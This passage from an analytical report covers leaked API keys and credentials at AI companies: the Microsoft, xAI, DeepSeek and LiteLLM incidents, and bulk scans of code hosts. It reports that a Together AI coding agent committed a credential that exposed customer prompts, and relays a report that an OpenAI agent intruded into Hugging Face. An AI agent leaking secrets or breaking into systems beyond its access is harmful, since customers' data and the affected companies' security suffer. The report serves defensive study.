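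Wiz could not find a security contact at DeepSeek, so it wrote to every company email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. The article reports that Wiz received no reply, but that the exposed database was closed within half an hour. In Reuters' *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, cyber firm says*, Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, put the time at less than an hour.

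Luttwak also said that the database was so easy to find that Wiz believed others had found it too. Engadget reported that there was no evidence of this. DeepSeek's own records might have shown whether anyone had, but the company did not respond to Reuters. DeepSeek would have needed to replace the API keys in the logs.

### The four cases compared

| | Microsoft | Hugging Face tokens | xAI | DeepSeek |
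|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Signed link to a whole storage account in a public repository | Working tokens in public code | API keys in public repositories | Database without a login |
| What it opened | 38 terabytes of private data, plus the public models | Accounts of 723 organisations; over 10,000 private models | First key: at least 60 private or tuned models. Second key: at least 52 models | Over a million log entries, with chats and API keys |
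| Read or write | Read, write and delete | Read; 655 tokens also allowed writing | Running the models; no evidence of write access | Full control |
| How long | Almost three years | Unknown | First key: about 60 days. Second key: at least a day | Unknown |
| How it closed | Microsoft revoked the link two days after the report | Many owners revoked their tokens the same day | First key: revoked within a day of the report to xAI. Second key: still working on 14 July 2025 | Closed within an hour of the report |
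| Known misuse | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Most repairs were quick once a report reached someone who could act on it. In the two cases with known start dates, Microsoft's link and the first xAI key, nearly all of the exposure period came before that point.

### How the finders shape the evidence

The table lists famous companies partly because researchers and journalists prefer to investigate and write about them. Wiz examined DeepSeek because it was in the news. GitGuardian's system reported the xAI key at about the same time as hundreds of other secrets, and the key got a proper investigation only after Caturegli's post. The owners of the other secrets may have had equally serious leaks that nobody wrote about. Microsoft's link is a partial exception because Wiz found it during a general search for misconfigured storage, though Wiz still had to decide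 that the finding was worth publishing.

These four cases, like the Clearview case, cannot show how common such exposures are. A survey that starts from a fixed list of companies, such as Wiz's later survey of 50 AI companies, is better suited to measuring that.

Published cases probably also overrepresent long exposures, because researchers have many more chances to find a link that stays public for three years than a key that its owner revokes after an hour. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 60 days or three years as typical.

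Responsible researchers also stop early, so their reports often do not establish how far an intruder could have gone. Wiz did not test whether it could read other files on DeepSeek's server, and GitGuardian did not send prompts to xAI's private models. Lasso went further, creating a repository in Meta's account and downloading a private Microsoft model. This gave it unusually strong evidence, but it used other people's credentials without their permission.

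Microsoft has since told Trend Micro that using a token to access someone else's data violates the rules of its Azure bounty programme. It said researchers should report a suspicious link without trying it, and Microsoft will work out what the link opens. This protects the people whose data is in the storage account, but it also means that outsiders will depend on Microsoft to learn how large an exposure is. In 2023, by contrast, Wiz supplied the figure of 38 terabytes and the finding that the link allowed writing.

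Wiz, Lasso and GitGuardian all sell products meant to prevent or detect problems like the ones they found, which gives them a reason to emphasise the worst that could have happened. Wiz ends its post on Microsoft with instructions for its customers, and Lanyado recommends adopting a security product of the kind Lasso sells. Lanyado also says in the headline that the tokens left "millions" of users vulnerable. That is a reasonable estimate of how many people an attack might have reached, but there is no evidence that anyone was attacked.

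The finders' commercial motive is a weaker reason to doubt the basic facts. Microsoft confirmed the link and the dates, and KrebsOnSecurity reported on the xAI key separately from GitGuardian's post. The DeepSeek case depends most on Wiz's account because DeepSeek made no public comment, though the database was closed soon after Wiz's messages.

The last row of the table is the least informative because none of the accounts of these four cases includes the owner's logs. A researcher can show that outsiders could get in, but usually only those logs can show whether anyone did.

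## Intrusions in which attackers used a leaked key

Attackers were using keys from code repositories to get into companies' cloud storage well before today's AI companies had much to steal. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described two such breaches at Uber in a complaint that it revised in 2018. In May 2014 an intruder used an Amazon storage key that an Uber engineer had posted publicly on GitHub. The key gave full administrative access to all the data Uber stored there, and the intruder reached more than 100,000 drivers' names and licence numbers. In 2016 intruders got into a private Uber repository with passwords that engineers had reused and that had leaked from other sites. They found a key there and used it to download files containing more than 25 million names and email addresses. The FTC also alleged that Uber paid the intruders $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and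 did not tell the people affected for about a year.

### The key LiteLLM forgot to revoke

The most detailed account from an AI company comes from LiteLLM, which makes an open-source program of the same name that lets developers call more than 100 AI models through one format. Many companies run it as a gateway, a server that passes on all their staff's requests and stores the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other suppliers in its database. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, notes that an intruder who takes over one such server gets the keys to every AI account it uses. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that the program is present in 36% of cloud environments.

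On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system published a version that stole users' credentials. Two days later, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by two LiteLLM employees (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traced the attack to a mistake the company had made in May.

On 27 May someone committed a configuration file to one of LiteLLM's public repositories. The file contained the master key to the company's copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool through which AI agents could propose code changes on GitHub. LiteLLM noticed the error quickly, overwrote the commit and recognized that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key.

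The overwritten commit remained on GitHub, and Jensen and Wang link to it in their analysis. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) includes a picture of the leaked key.

The master key may have been easier to overlook because LiteLLM had issued it. GitHub's alerts to service providers don't help with such a key, because a company that runs a tool on its own servers has no outside provider to remind it to change the key. The company has to do that itself, and the simplest way to confirm the change is to check that the tool rejects the old key.

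Revoking the key in May would have prevented everything that followed. It was also the only decision in the chain of events that didn't require foresight, because LiteLLM already knew that the key had leaked and had to be revoked.

### From an experimental tool to every repository

The master key stayed valid for another 136 days. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token there. LiteLLM had given the platform this token so it could propose changes to code on GitHub. The token came from the account of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so the attacker could now change or delete anything in the organisation.

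Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, did not block access. GitHub's command-line program had obtained the token after the owner completed that check, so anyone who copied the token could skip the check. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but according to Jensen and Wang, it does not do so when someone uses such a token.

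The Agent Platform only needed to submit proposals for other people to review. A separate account limited to that task would have been enough, and an attacker who stole its token could have done little more than suggest changes. Developers often give an experimental tool a powerful personal token because the token is already on their machine and everything works the first time. The risk is easy to miss when the tool is new and nothing important seems to depend on it.

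At 22:11 UTC the same day, the attacker added temporary branches to two internal repositories and ran the build pipeline on them. This exposed pipeline secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers who could approve changes. Minutes later the attacker deleted the records of both runs.

LiteLLM could have kept the engineers' personal tokens out of the pipeline. It could also have withheld powerful secrets from unreviewed branches, although an attacker with an owner's token might have changed that setting. An alert for deleted run records would have been useful because legitimate developers have little reason to delete them within minutes. On 10 October, LiteLLM still had eleven days to revoke the tokens before the attacker published anything.

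The attacker also took tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems for more. Jensen and Wang say the attacker mainly targeted keys to the AI services that LiteLLM uses.

### A malicious release with a genuine signature

LiteLLM publishes its software from a separate repository with strict rules about who may approve changes. The attacker first sought approval there for a change that would have made the release system take its code from a repository the attacker controlled, which had almost the same name as the real one. After failing to get approval, the attacker used the owner's token between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October to switch off the restrictions and push the change directly.

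So the approval rules did their job against the two engineers' tokens, and only the owner's token defeated them.

The attacker still needed approval to publish a release. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

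Keeping the device would certainly have made the release harder, and the attacker had waited eleven days, perhaps for an opportunity like this one. But keeping it might not have prevented the release, since Jensen and Wang acknowledge that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. The device protected LiteLLM against the theft of an engineer's token, but much less against the theft of the owner's token, a copy of which was stored in an experimental tool.

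In its first notice, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". The later analysis does not support the word "independent". Two-factor authentication, the approval rules and the physical device were separate controls, but one token let the attacker bypass the first two and could have let them remove the third.

The release system then built and signed the malicious version as usual. A digital signature lets users confirm that a file came from the publisher and has not been changed since. Both were true of the malicious version, so checking its signature would have reassured users. LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and by mid-November had moved to a method that does not rely on a stored key. This leaves no key for a future intruder to copy, but the October attacker did not need to copy one because LiteLLM's own release system signed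 the malicious version.

### Two and a half hours online

At about 11:40 UTC, before 5 a.m. in California, version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers install software. Six minutes later, LiteLLM's system published Docker images, or ready-to-run copies, of the same version.

Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, according to The Hacker News. LiteLLM became aware of the release shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked it at 13:23, after an hour and 43 minutes. The Docker images stayed up for about two and a half hours, until 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. A company that releases software automatically around the clock also needs someone available to withdraw it.

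Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). If people downloaded the package at a steady rate, about three quarters of the downloads from PyPI came after Machluf's report. Probably far fewer than 49,000 organisations were affected, because automated build systems often download a package again for every job. Martin's "tens of thousands of users" therefore seems too high for the number of victims, unless individuals made many of the downloads.

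Users who installed LiteLLM during that period received the malicious version if their systems were set to install the newest one. Users who had already pinned an earlier version did not receive it, nor did enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry.

Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could run with stolen keys to Amazon's cloud. Wiz recognised this as the usual pattern of LLMjacking. It also fits the attacker's behaviour inside LiteLLM, where they had mainly targeted keys to AI services.

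By then, PyPI had been blocking the release for nearly three hours. Removing the package protected people who had not yet installed it, but not those whose keys had already been taken. A user who installed it in the first few minutes had roughly four hours to learn of the theft, work out which keys the machine could access, and replace them. LiteLLM advised everyone who had installed the version on an internet-connected computer to assume that their credentials had been stolen.

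LiteLLM had to do the same at a much larger scale. In May it could have closed the leak by changing one master key. In October it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account and began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, including tokens it had no particular reason to think the attacker had taken.

### The March compromise and Mercor

The October compromise was LiteLLM's second of the year. On 24 March 2026, attackers had published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. In its *Security Update*, LiteLLM described a maintainer's PyPI account as possibly compromised and said it suspected a connection with Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised shortly before. According to PyTorchKR's summary of PyPI's report, the attackers uploaded the malicious versions with an API token they had stolen through Trivy.

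Unlike the credentials in the other cases, the LiteLLM token used in March was stolen, not published by mistake. The case still followed the same course afterwards, because the token let an outsider publish software under LiteLLM's name and collect the keys of everyone who installed it.

CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes in March, a different figure from Wiz's count for October. It also reports that 2,337 other packages on PyPI depended on LiteLLM and that 88% of them allowed the malicious versions, so a developer could have installed a malicious version without choosing to use LiteLLM.

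eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* relays researchers' findings that the attack may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines, but adds that estimates vary considerably. Exposed credentials are not always used, but some attackers did use the ones they stole. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports that Wiz saw attackers checking stolen secrets and exploring the accounts those secrets gave access to within as little as 24 hours.

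The October attacker was faster, taking four and a half hours. Two attacks are too few to establish a trend, and these times depend on when Wiz saw the activity. But they suggest that a victim who waits until the next working day to replace its keys may be too late.

The best-known victim of the March attack is Mercor, a training-data supplier that confirmed a breach, which Nolan traced to LiteLLM. The explanation is plausible because the malicious versions took cloud keys and repository tokens, which an intruder would need to reach a data company's storage. The case is good evidence that the March attack harmed an AI data supplier, but the intruder's path inside Mercor is much less clear than the path inside LiteLLM in October. LiteLLM has named each key used in October, in order, whereas Mercor's confirmation does not establish which stolen credential opened which data.

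Investigators have linked the March campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members. LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

After the March attack, LiteLLM paused its releases and built a new pipeline with isolated environments, stronger security checks and a separate repository for releases. LiteLLM acknowledges that this work did not prevent the October attack, but it did make publishing without permission harder. In March one stolen token was enough to upload a package directly to PyPI, while in October the attacker had to change the release system's settings, and the separate repository's approval rules blocked the attacker until they used the owner's token. An owner could still change who had permission to publish, and the new pipeline did not cover the owner's token.

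### Together AI's coding agent

Together AI runs open AI models for customers, who send it prompts and pay for the responses. In *Security event* (2026), published on 21 November, Together AI told customers that some prompts from June and July had leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details of that statement.

Together AI had kept samples of customers' requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 in a private repository on Hugging Face. Most of the requests dated from 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July. The company says it was authorised to collect them for software testing.

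An AI coding agent helping to develop xorl, one of Together AI's public GitHub repositories, committed a credential that opened the private store of prompts. Together AI's automated scanner detected the credential and the company reverted the commit, but an outsider had already copied the credential and downloaded the samples.

The scanner recognised the secret too late to stop the attacker because it examined the code only after publication. A check that blocked the upload would have kept the key from being published. Faisal reports that Together AI reverted the commit, but not when it revoked the credential. A revert leaves the old commit in the repository's history, so if the company relied on the revert alone for any period, the store stayed open until the key was revoked.

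Faisal calls the case "an awkward first for the industry" because an agent made the mistake, but the agent's role is easy to exaggerate. An Uber engineer made much the same mistake in 2014, and a reviewer can miss a key in code written by a person or an agent. Agents do make review less reliable, because they produce code faster than people can read it. But it matters more that an agent working on public code could reach a key to customers' prompts. If Together AI had given it a key to invented test data instead, the same mistake would have exposed nothing of value.

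The intruder then searched the prompts for credentials to other services and tested the ones they found. Five were canaries from an experiment by the security company Dragos. Together AI was still checking whether the samples also contained real credentials.

A large collection of prompts very likely contains some real keys, because programmers paste configuration files into AI models when they want help with an error, and coding agents routinely send whole files. A customer whose key was in one of these samples had not published it, so scanning its own repositories would not have revealed the exposure. The customer could learn of it only from Together AI or from its own access logs.

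Together AI has since begun moving to credentials that have a narrow scope or expire quickly, and to access without a stored key where a service supports it. It now checks every proposed code change for credentials and has revised its rules for coding agents. It has also made "zero data retention", under which it does not keep customers' prompts, the default for new accounts. This last change would help against any kind of intrusion, because attackers cannot steal prompts that the company has not stored. Existing customers have to turn the setting on themselves, and Together AI advises those with sensitive data to do so.

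Together AI says that it has no reason to believe the intruder passed the prompts on, and that it understands the samples have been deleted. Faisal does not say what that understanding is based on. Even if the intruder promised to delete the files, or showed that one copy was gone, the company could not rule out another copy. It has hired an outside forensic firm and is working with the police, so it may be able to say more later.

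### Intrusions at Hugging Face

An intrusion at Hugging Face can expose many companies at once, as the malicious LiteLLM releases did. After the 2024 incident involving the secrets of its hosted applications, Hugging Face revoked its own tokens found among those secrets, but users had to replace their other keys themselves. A platform can't revoke keys it didn't issue, so a key to a customer's database or another company's AI model keeps working until the customer or that company disables it.

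Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced another intrusion in July 2026, this time into part of the infrastructure that runs its service. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. AInauten's *OpenAI Models Compromised a Customer at a Second Tech Firm*, which relays a Bloomberg report, identifies the intruder as an AI agent from OpenAI.

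A credential can widen an intrusion considerably if several services share it, because an intruder who enters the least protected service can then access whatever the others can. A credential with more permissions than its service needs, like the one in LiteLLM's Agent Platform, can also widen an intrusion. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models, datasets or applications. On 16 July it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data.

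### What victims know and what they leave out

Outsiders usually cannot establish the order and cause of events in an intrusion, but the victim often can. Researchers could download LiteLLM's malicious release and see that it stole credentials, but only the company was well placed to connect that release with a key it had failed to revoke five months earlier.

A victim's early account of an intrusion can be wrong, even when the company is trying to be candid. LiteLLM first believed that the attacker had taken a developer's GitHub token from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet, though it had not yet determined how the attacker got in. The suspicion was reasonable because in March the company had reported a separate fault that could write users' API keys into its logs. But the later analysis gave a different cause, and Jensen and Wang describe some of the earlier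 statements as inaccurate or incomplete.

LiteLLM left the original text online with a note pointing to the correction. The first explanation also still appears elsewhere, for example in PyTorchKR's summary. A defender who read only that version would reasonably have checked what their servers write to logs, but might have missed the more basic need to revoke a key after deleting it.

A victim's evidence may also have gaps. The attacker deleted records of pipeline runs on 10 and 21 October. LiteLLM still reconstructed the sequence and expresses confidence in it, presumably because other logs survived. A company with fewer logs might have seen only the malicious release and never found the cause.

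Jensen and Wang report nothing between 27 May and 10 October. They do not say how the attacker found the key, or whether anyone else used it during those four and a half months. These details would help other companies judge how quickly they have to act after a leak. If the attacker found the key in May and saved it for later, even revoking it in the summer might have been early enough. If several people had already used it by October, the October attacker may only have been the one who was noticed.

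Companies also have reasons to leave details out of their disclosures. A precise account of what an intruder took can help customers who want to sue, and the police may ask a company to withhold details during an investigation. Together AI's disclosure, as Faisal relates it, gives the dates of the prompts but not the date of the intrusion or how long the agent's commit stayed up before it was removed. The intrusion probably took place at some point in the four months after mid-July, when Together AI collected the last main group of samples.

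Some victims would probably have disclosed less, or nothing, if outsiders had not already known about the intrusion. LiteLLM's malicious release was on a public site, and a researcher reported it before the company noticed. Together AI published its statement two days after Dragos described its experiment, although the timing alone does not prove that one led to the other. Uber, by contrast, kept its 2016 breach quiet for a year because the intruders had copied files from private storage and accepted money for their silence.

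Wiz saw the attacker trying stolen Amazon keys on the day of the attack, so at least some users of the October release had lost credentials. When Martin wrote about the attack five days later, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

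## Scans of public code for working keys

Researchers measure how common leaked keys are by collecting public code in bulk, searching all of it the same way and counting the keys that still work.

### How a scan arrives at its total

In a scan, the researcher usually collects code, searches it for strings that look like secrets, removes duplicates and tests the remaining strings with the services that issued them. Choices at each step can change the total severalfold, so published totals are rarely comparable.

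Collecting only the current files of each repository is quickest, but it misses secrets that developers deleted without revoking. Apiiro, a software security company, measured this gap for the files in which the AI coding assistant Claude Code saves a project's settings. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), current copies of these files on GitHub held 1,379 different secrets, and older versions held another 734, about a third of the total, that no current copy contained.

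Many services give their keys a recognisable format, such as fixed opening characters, which a scanner can match reliably. Passwords have no fixed format, so a scanner can only estimate whether a string is one from how random it looks and what surrounds it. These "generic" secrets made up about 45% of GitGuardian's findings in 2025. A loose detection rule flags sample text as secrets, while a strict one misses real passwords.

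GitGuardian tightened its filter for its 2026 report and recalculated earlier years. Its previous report counted 23.8 million new secrets on GitHub in 2024, the figure that appears in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. The new report counts 28.65 million for 2025 and calls this a 34% increase, which implies about 21.4 million for 2024. The new filter presumably removed the other 2.4 million. Measured against the old total, the increase is 21%.

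Duplicates matter even more, because developers copy keys between files and other people copy whole repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* describes a study by Truffle Security, which makes a secret scanner. The company found AWS keys 431,875 times in code histories, datasets, software packages and build logs, but only 64,024 of the key pairs were different. Of these, 10,616 were complete enough to use, and 88% of those, about 9,300, still worked. A reported total therefore depends on whether it counts findings, different key pairs or working keys.

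Testing whether the secrets work usually shrinks the total again. In configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets and confirmed that 2,117 worked. But scanners can't confirm some secrets, such as the password to a server inside a company's network, because there is no public service to test them against. Truffle Security's *Scanning 1.2 Million DotNetFiddle Snippets for Secrets*, about a site for sharing short programs, reports 140 confirmed secrets. A separate search found a working key, missing from the 140, that could have let its holder sign in to a customer-support system as any user. Counts of confirmed keys are therefore too low, and counts of matched strings include many that no longer work or never did.

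### Wiz's study of the Forbes AI 50

In November 2025, Wiz published a scan of the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Wiz used the list unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on which companies were in the news.

Wiz assumed that GitHub, the companies' own tools and firms looking for publicity had already searched the companies' official repositories. It therefore extended its search to old versions of files, forks, deleted forks, the logs of automated jobs, and gists, which are short files that GitHub users share outside a repository. It searched the public repositories of employees and contributors, whom it identified from public traces and then confirmed. It also scanned for key formats that many scanners did not recognise, from newer AI services such as Perplexity, Groq and Weights & Biases.

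Wiz reported verified leaks at 65% of the companies with a GitHub presence. Its post explains that the analysis left out "the few without a GitHub presence". The figure can't be a share of all 50 companies on the list, because 65% of 50 is 32.5. Wiz's overview makes this mistake easy by saying that it "looked at 50 leading AI companies", and ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* repeats it. The trade news site SecurityWeek correctly gives the 65% as a share of the firms with a GitHub footprint.

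Wiz does not give the exact number of companies it analysed. Its 65% figure could mean 31 of 48 companies, 30 of 46 or 28 of 43. Around 30 companies probably had a leak, which is about 60% of the full list of 50.

A company counted as leaking if Wiz found a single verified secret anywhere in this wide search. One leaking company had 14 members in its GitHub organisation but no public repositories, so a scan of its official public code would have found nothing. The largest company without a leak had 60 public repositories and 28 members. Wiz had set out to show that any AI company with a big enough presence on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets", but it acknowledges that it did not find one at every company.

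The study cannot show that AI companies are more careless than others, because Wiz did not search a comparable group of non-AI companies in the same way. Wiz also points out that investors value the leaking companies at more than $400 billion in total, but that figure does not measure what the leaked keys gave access to.

Keys for Weights & Biases, ElevenLabs and Hugging Face were among the most common leaked secrets that could have a serious impact. Several companies had leaked keys to their own products. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, had left several keys to its monitoring service in code, notebooks and settings files. Some of these keys could manage LangChain's organisation on that service and would have let an outsider list its members. Employees who use their company's product at work get keys like any customer, and scanners may not yet recognise a young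 company's key format. Wiz advises AI companies to ask the makers of scanners to add their key formats.

LangChain fixed its leaks promptly, but almost half of Wiz's reports either reached nobody or got no reply. Many companies had no official channel for such reports. Wiz counts reports rather than companies and doesn't say how many it sent, so the number of companies that failed to answer is unknown.

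### Half a million working keys in The Stack v3

The largest scan searched all of The Stack v3, a dataset built to train language models. The dataset is a copy of 224 million public GitHub repositories, with 58 billion files, as they stood when collection ended on 7 August 2025. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that 543,699 different credentials found in the scan still worked when the company tested them on 27 and 28 July 2026. They appeared in 1,103,438 places.

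The second half of the title is true by definition, because the scan counted only unrevoked keys. Owners may have revoked any number of others in the eleven months between collection and testing.

The dataset records when someone last changed each file, and Truffle Security treated this as the date of the leak. If a developer committed a key in 2019 and corrected a comment in the same file in 2023, the key counts as a leak from 2023. Where a key appeared in several files, the company used the earliest date. This method generally understates the age of leaks. Even so, the median age was 784 days, a tenth of the keys were more than 6.3 years old, and the oldest was in a file last changed in 2009.

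A file's date can also overstate how long a key was exposed. If a company publishes a repository that used to be private, a key may have been in it for years before outsiders could read it. This probably affects a minority of the keys, but it is a reason not to rely on the very oldest ones.

The median age of 784 days describes the keys that still worked in July 2026, not the time a typical owner takes to revoke one. Collection ended 354 days before the test began, so every key in the count was at least that old. A scan that tested keys on the day it collected them would have included fresh leaks and found a lower median. Keys that stay valid for years are also more likely to be in any such count than keys that their owners revoke within a week.

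The Stack v3 contains only the main branch of each repository, without its history, so the scan missed every key that a developer had deleted from the current files, including the thousands that Brizinov recovered from erased commits. The number of working keys on GitHub must be well above 543,699, though Apiiro's figures for one type of file are a poor basis for estimating the difference.

Truffle Security argues that the problem is getting worse. It found 3.72 working keys per million files last changed in 2014, 9.54 in 2022, 11.09 in 2023 and 11.62 in the first seven months of 2025. Comparing rates is sensible because the dataset has 451 million files from 2014 and 10.4 billion from 2024.

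But the keys from 2014 have had twelve years to stop working, and those from 2025 little more than one. GitGuardian found that about a third of keys from 2022 stopped working within four years. At that rate, about 30% of the 2014 keys would still work in 2026, so developers would have leaked about 12.6 keys per million files in 2014, slightly more than the 2025 figure. This calculation is rough because GitGuardian's measurement covers only four years, but it means the threefold rise could be entirely due to older keys having had longer to stop working. The 2025 rate is still solid evidence that developers have not stopped leaking keys, even though since February 2024 GitHub has by default blocked uploads of secrets it recognises.

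The largest group, 69,041 credentials, belonged to Google Cloud service accounts, which are identities for programs. The next largest groups were 51,067 MongoDB connection strings, which contain a database's address and usually its password, and 33,343 Google API keys. Some of the Google keys may be harmless, because developers are supposed to put Google Maps keys in public web pages. However, a key in the same format can also run Google's Gemini models at the owner's expense, and the format alone doesn't show which kind a key is.

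### GitGuardian's annual count

GitGuardian monitors new public commits on GitHub and counted 28.65 million secrets that developers added in 2025. The company confirmed some types of secret before counting them but relied on the format for others, so the total is not a count of working keys. Revoking a secret later does not lower the total, because GitGuardian counts each secret in the year it appears.

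Leaked secrets grew by 34% in 2025 while public commits grew by 43%, so developers leaked slightly fewer secrets per commit than the year before. The report calls the growth in leaks an acceleration, but the increase in code on GitHub explains most of the extra leaks.

GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 keys for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024, including 113,000 for DeepSeek. Keys for AI services made up about 4.5% of all the secrets it counted. Some of the growth may come from better detection, because GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. It reprocessed older data with its updated system, which should limit the effect.

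Leaks of keys for services used alongside a model, such as search and storage, grew about five times as fast as leaks of keys for the leading model companies. These services include Weights & Biases, whose leaked keys had exposed one AI company's training data.

GitGuardian also found that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret over the year, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for commits by people alone, and fell to 13 in December, matching the human rate. The yearly and monthly figures are slightly inconsistent, since a year can't average 3.2% if no month exceeded 3.1%. GitGuardian may have calculated them differently.

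The leak rate began to fall around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and GitGuardian suggests that the model or the way people used it had improved. The users must have changed too, because the number of these commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. From April the commits were on average about twice as long as others, and a commit with twice as many lines has roughly twice as many chances to include a key. GitGuardian's report page still gives a leak rate of about twice the baseline, which was no longer true by the end of the year it covers. In its summary, the company cautions against treating the difference as a simple failure of the tool.

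Apiiro's scan of GitHub found secrets in settings files written by Claude Code, which asks permission before it runs most commands. If a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program may save the command word for word in the project's settings file, including any password in it. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file, and 1,122 of them contained at least one secret. It did not test the secrets, though one company confirmed that its key had worked. The file had been in half of the affected repositories for at least 217 days. A more careful model would not necessarily help, because the program itself writes the file, and Apiiro reproduced the problem with recent models.

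The same file also appears in software packages that developers publish. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports a scan that found the file in 428 of about 46,500 packages. Thirty-three of those files contained working credentials, a much higher share than Apiiro found on GitHub, though Apiiro did not test whether credentials worked. The sample is small. A developer who checks only the repository could miss credentials in the published package.

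### Gitee and other code hosts

Most scans cover GitHub and so miss much of China's AI industry. Ben Zimmermann, an independent researcher, scanned 7.25 million public repositories on Gitee, a Chinese code host, including their full histories. The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026) reports that he counted each working credential once, however many repositories contained it. Nearly half of the credentials dated from 2025.

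The largest group was 9,473 keys for Alibaba's cloud. There were also 3,170 keys for DeepSeek, 1,489 for the model platform of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and 1,348 for OpenAI. These three AI services alone account for 23% of the total. AI services have a far smaller share of GitGuardian's count, but GitGuardian did not limit its count to working keys. One credential had administrator rights over an organisation's account on a large AI platform, which Zimmermann did not name.

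Luke Marshall, a security engineer, carried out similar scans of two other hosts. Marshall (2025), in *Scanning 2.6 million public Bitbucket Cloud repositories for secrets*, found more than 6,000 working secrets. For GitLab, Techzine's *Large-scale GitLab scan reveals more than 17,000 leaked secrets* gives Marshall's exact count as 17,430, from more than 2,800 organisations. Dividing each total by the number of repositories gives similar rates:

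| Code host | Public repositories scanned | Working secrets | Secrets per million repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (The Stack v3) | 224.6 million | 543,699 | about 2,400 |
| Gitee | 7.25 million | 26,400 | about 3,600 |
| GitLab | 5.6 million | 17,430 | about 3,100 |
| Bitbucket | 2.6 million | over 6,000 | about 2,300 |

The GitHub rate would be higher if the dataset had included old versions of files, so the table doesn't show that GitHub's users are more careful than Gitee's. The rates are still surprisingly close, given that different people scanned different sites. The scans are not fully independent, because Zimmermann and Marshall both used Truffle Security's scanner and would have missed the same kinds of secret.

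### Code that companies left open by mistake

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored in 2025 and in 32.2% of the internal ones. Developers are less careful when they expect only colleagues to read their code. A company that opens a private repository by accident, as Clearview AI did, is therefore much more likely to expose a secret than one that publishes code deliberately.

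GitGuardian also searched the internet for Docker image registries and companies' own GitLab servers that outsiders could read without proper authentication. It found thousands, containing 80,000 secrets, of which about 10,000 worked. Secrets in the Docker images were somewhat more likely to work than those on the GitLab servers, probably because the images are closer to the software that companies run. Some owners later closed public access to their registries without revoking the keys, which continued to work.

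Companies can make a related mistake when they put a website online. Git keeps a project's history in a hidden folder, and a developer who copies the whole project to a web server may copy that folder too. If the server doesn't block access to it, a visitor can retrieve the source code and every old version, even though the company never published a repository. Steer's *We found 28,000 .git repos sitting wide open. Here's what was inside*, published by the security firm Intruder in August 2026, describes a scan for this fault. The scan started with 40 million web addresses that seemed likely to host a repository. About 3.5 million had an active website, and 28,000 of those, or 0.8%, exposed the folder.

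The folders contained more than 400 AWS keys and 123 OpenAI keys. Many of the credentials still worked, but Steer doesn't say how many. The post also lists 107 "live" keys for the payment company Stripe, but only a handful were still valid. Stripe uses "live" for keys that handle real payments rather than tests, whether or not they still work.

In 2026 Mysterium VPN, a privacy company, reported 4,964,815 internet addresses with an accessible Git folder, 177 times Steer's figure. Mysterium VPN searched the whole internet, whereas Steer selected addresses with promising names. Its figure also counts addresses, and one organisation can have many. NHIMG, a site about machine credentials, warns that the millions are not confirmed separate organisations. In 252,733 cases the folder's configuration file contained a credential, often a password in a repository's web address.

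### Evidence of harm

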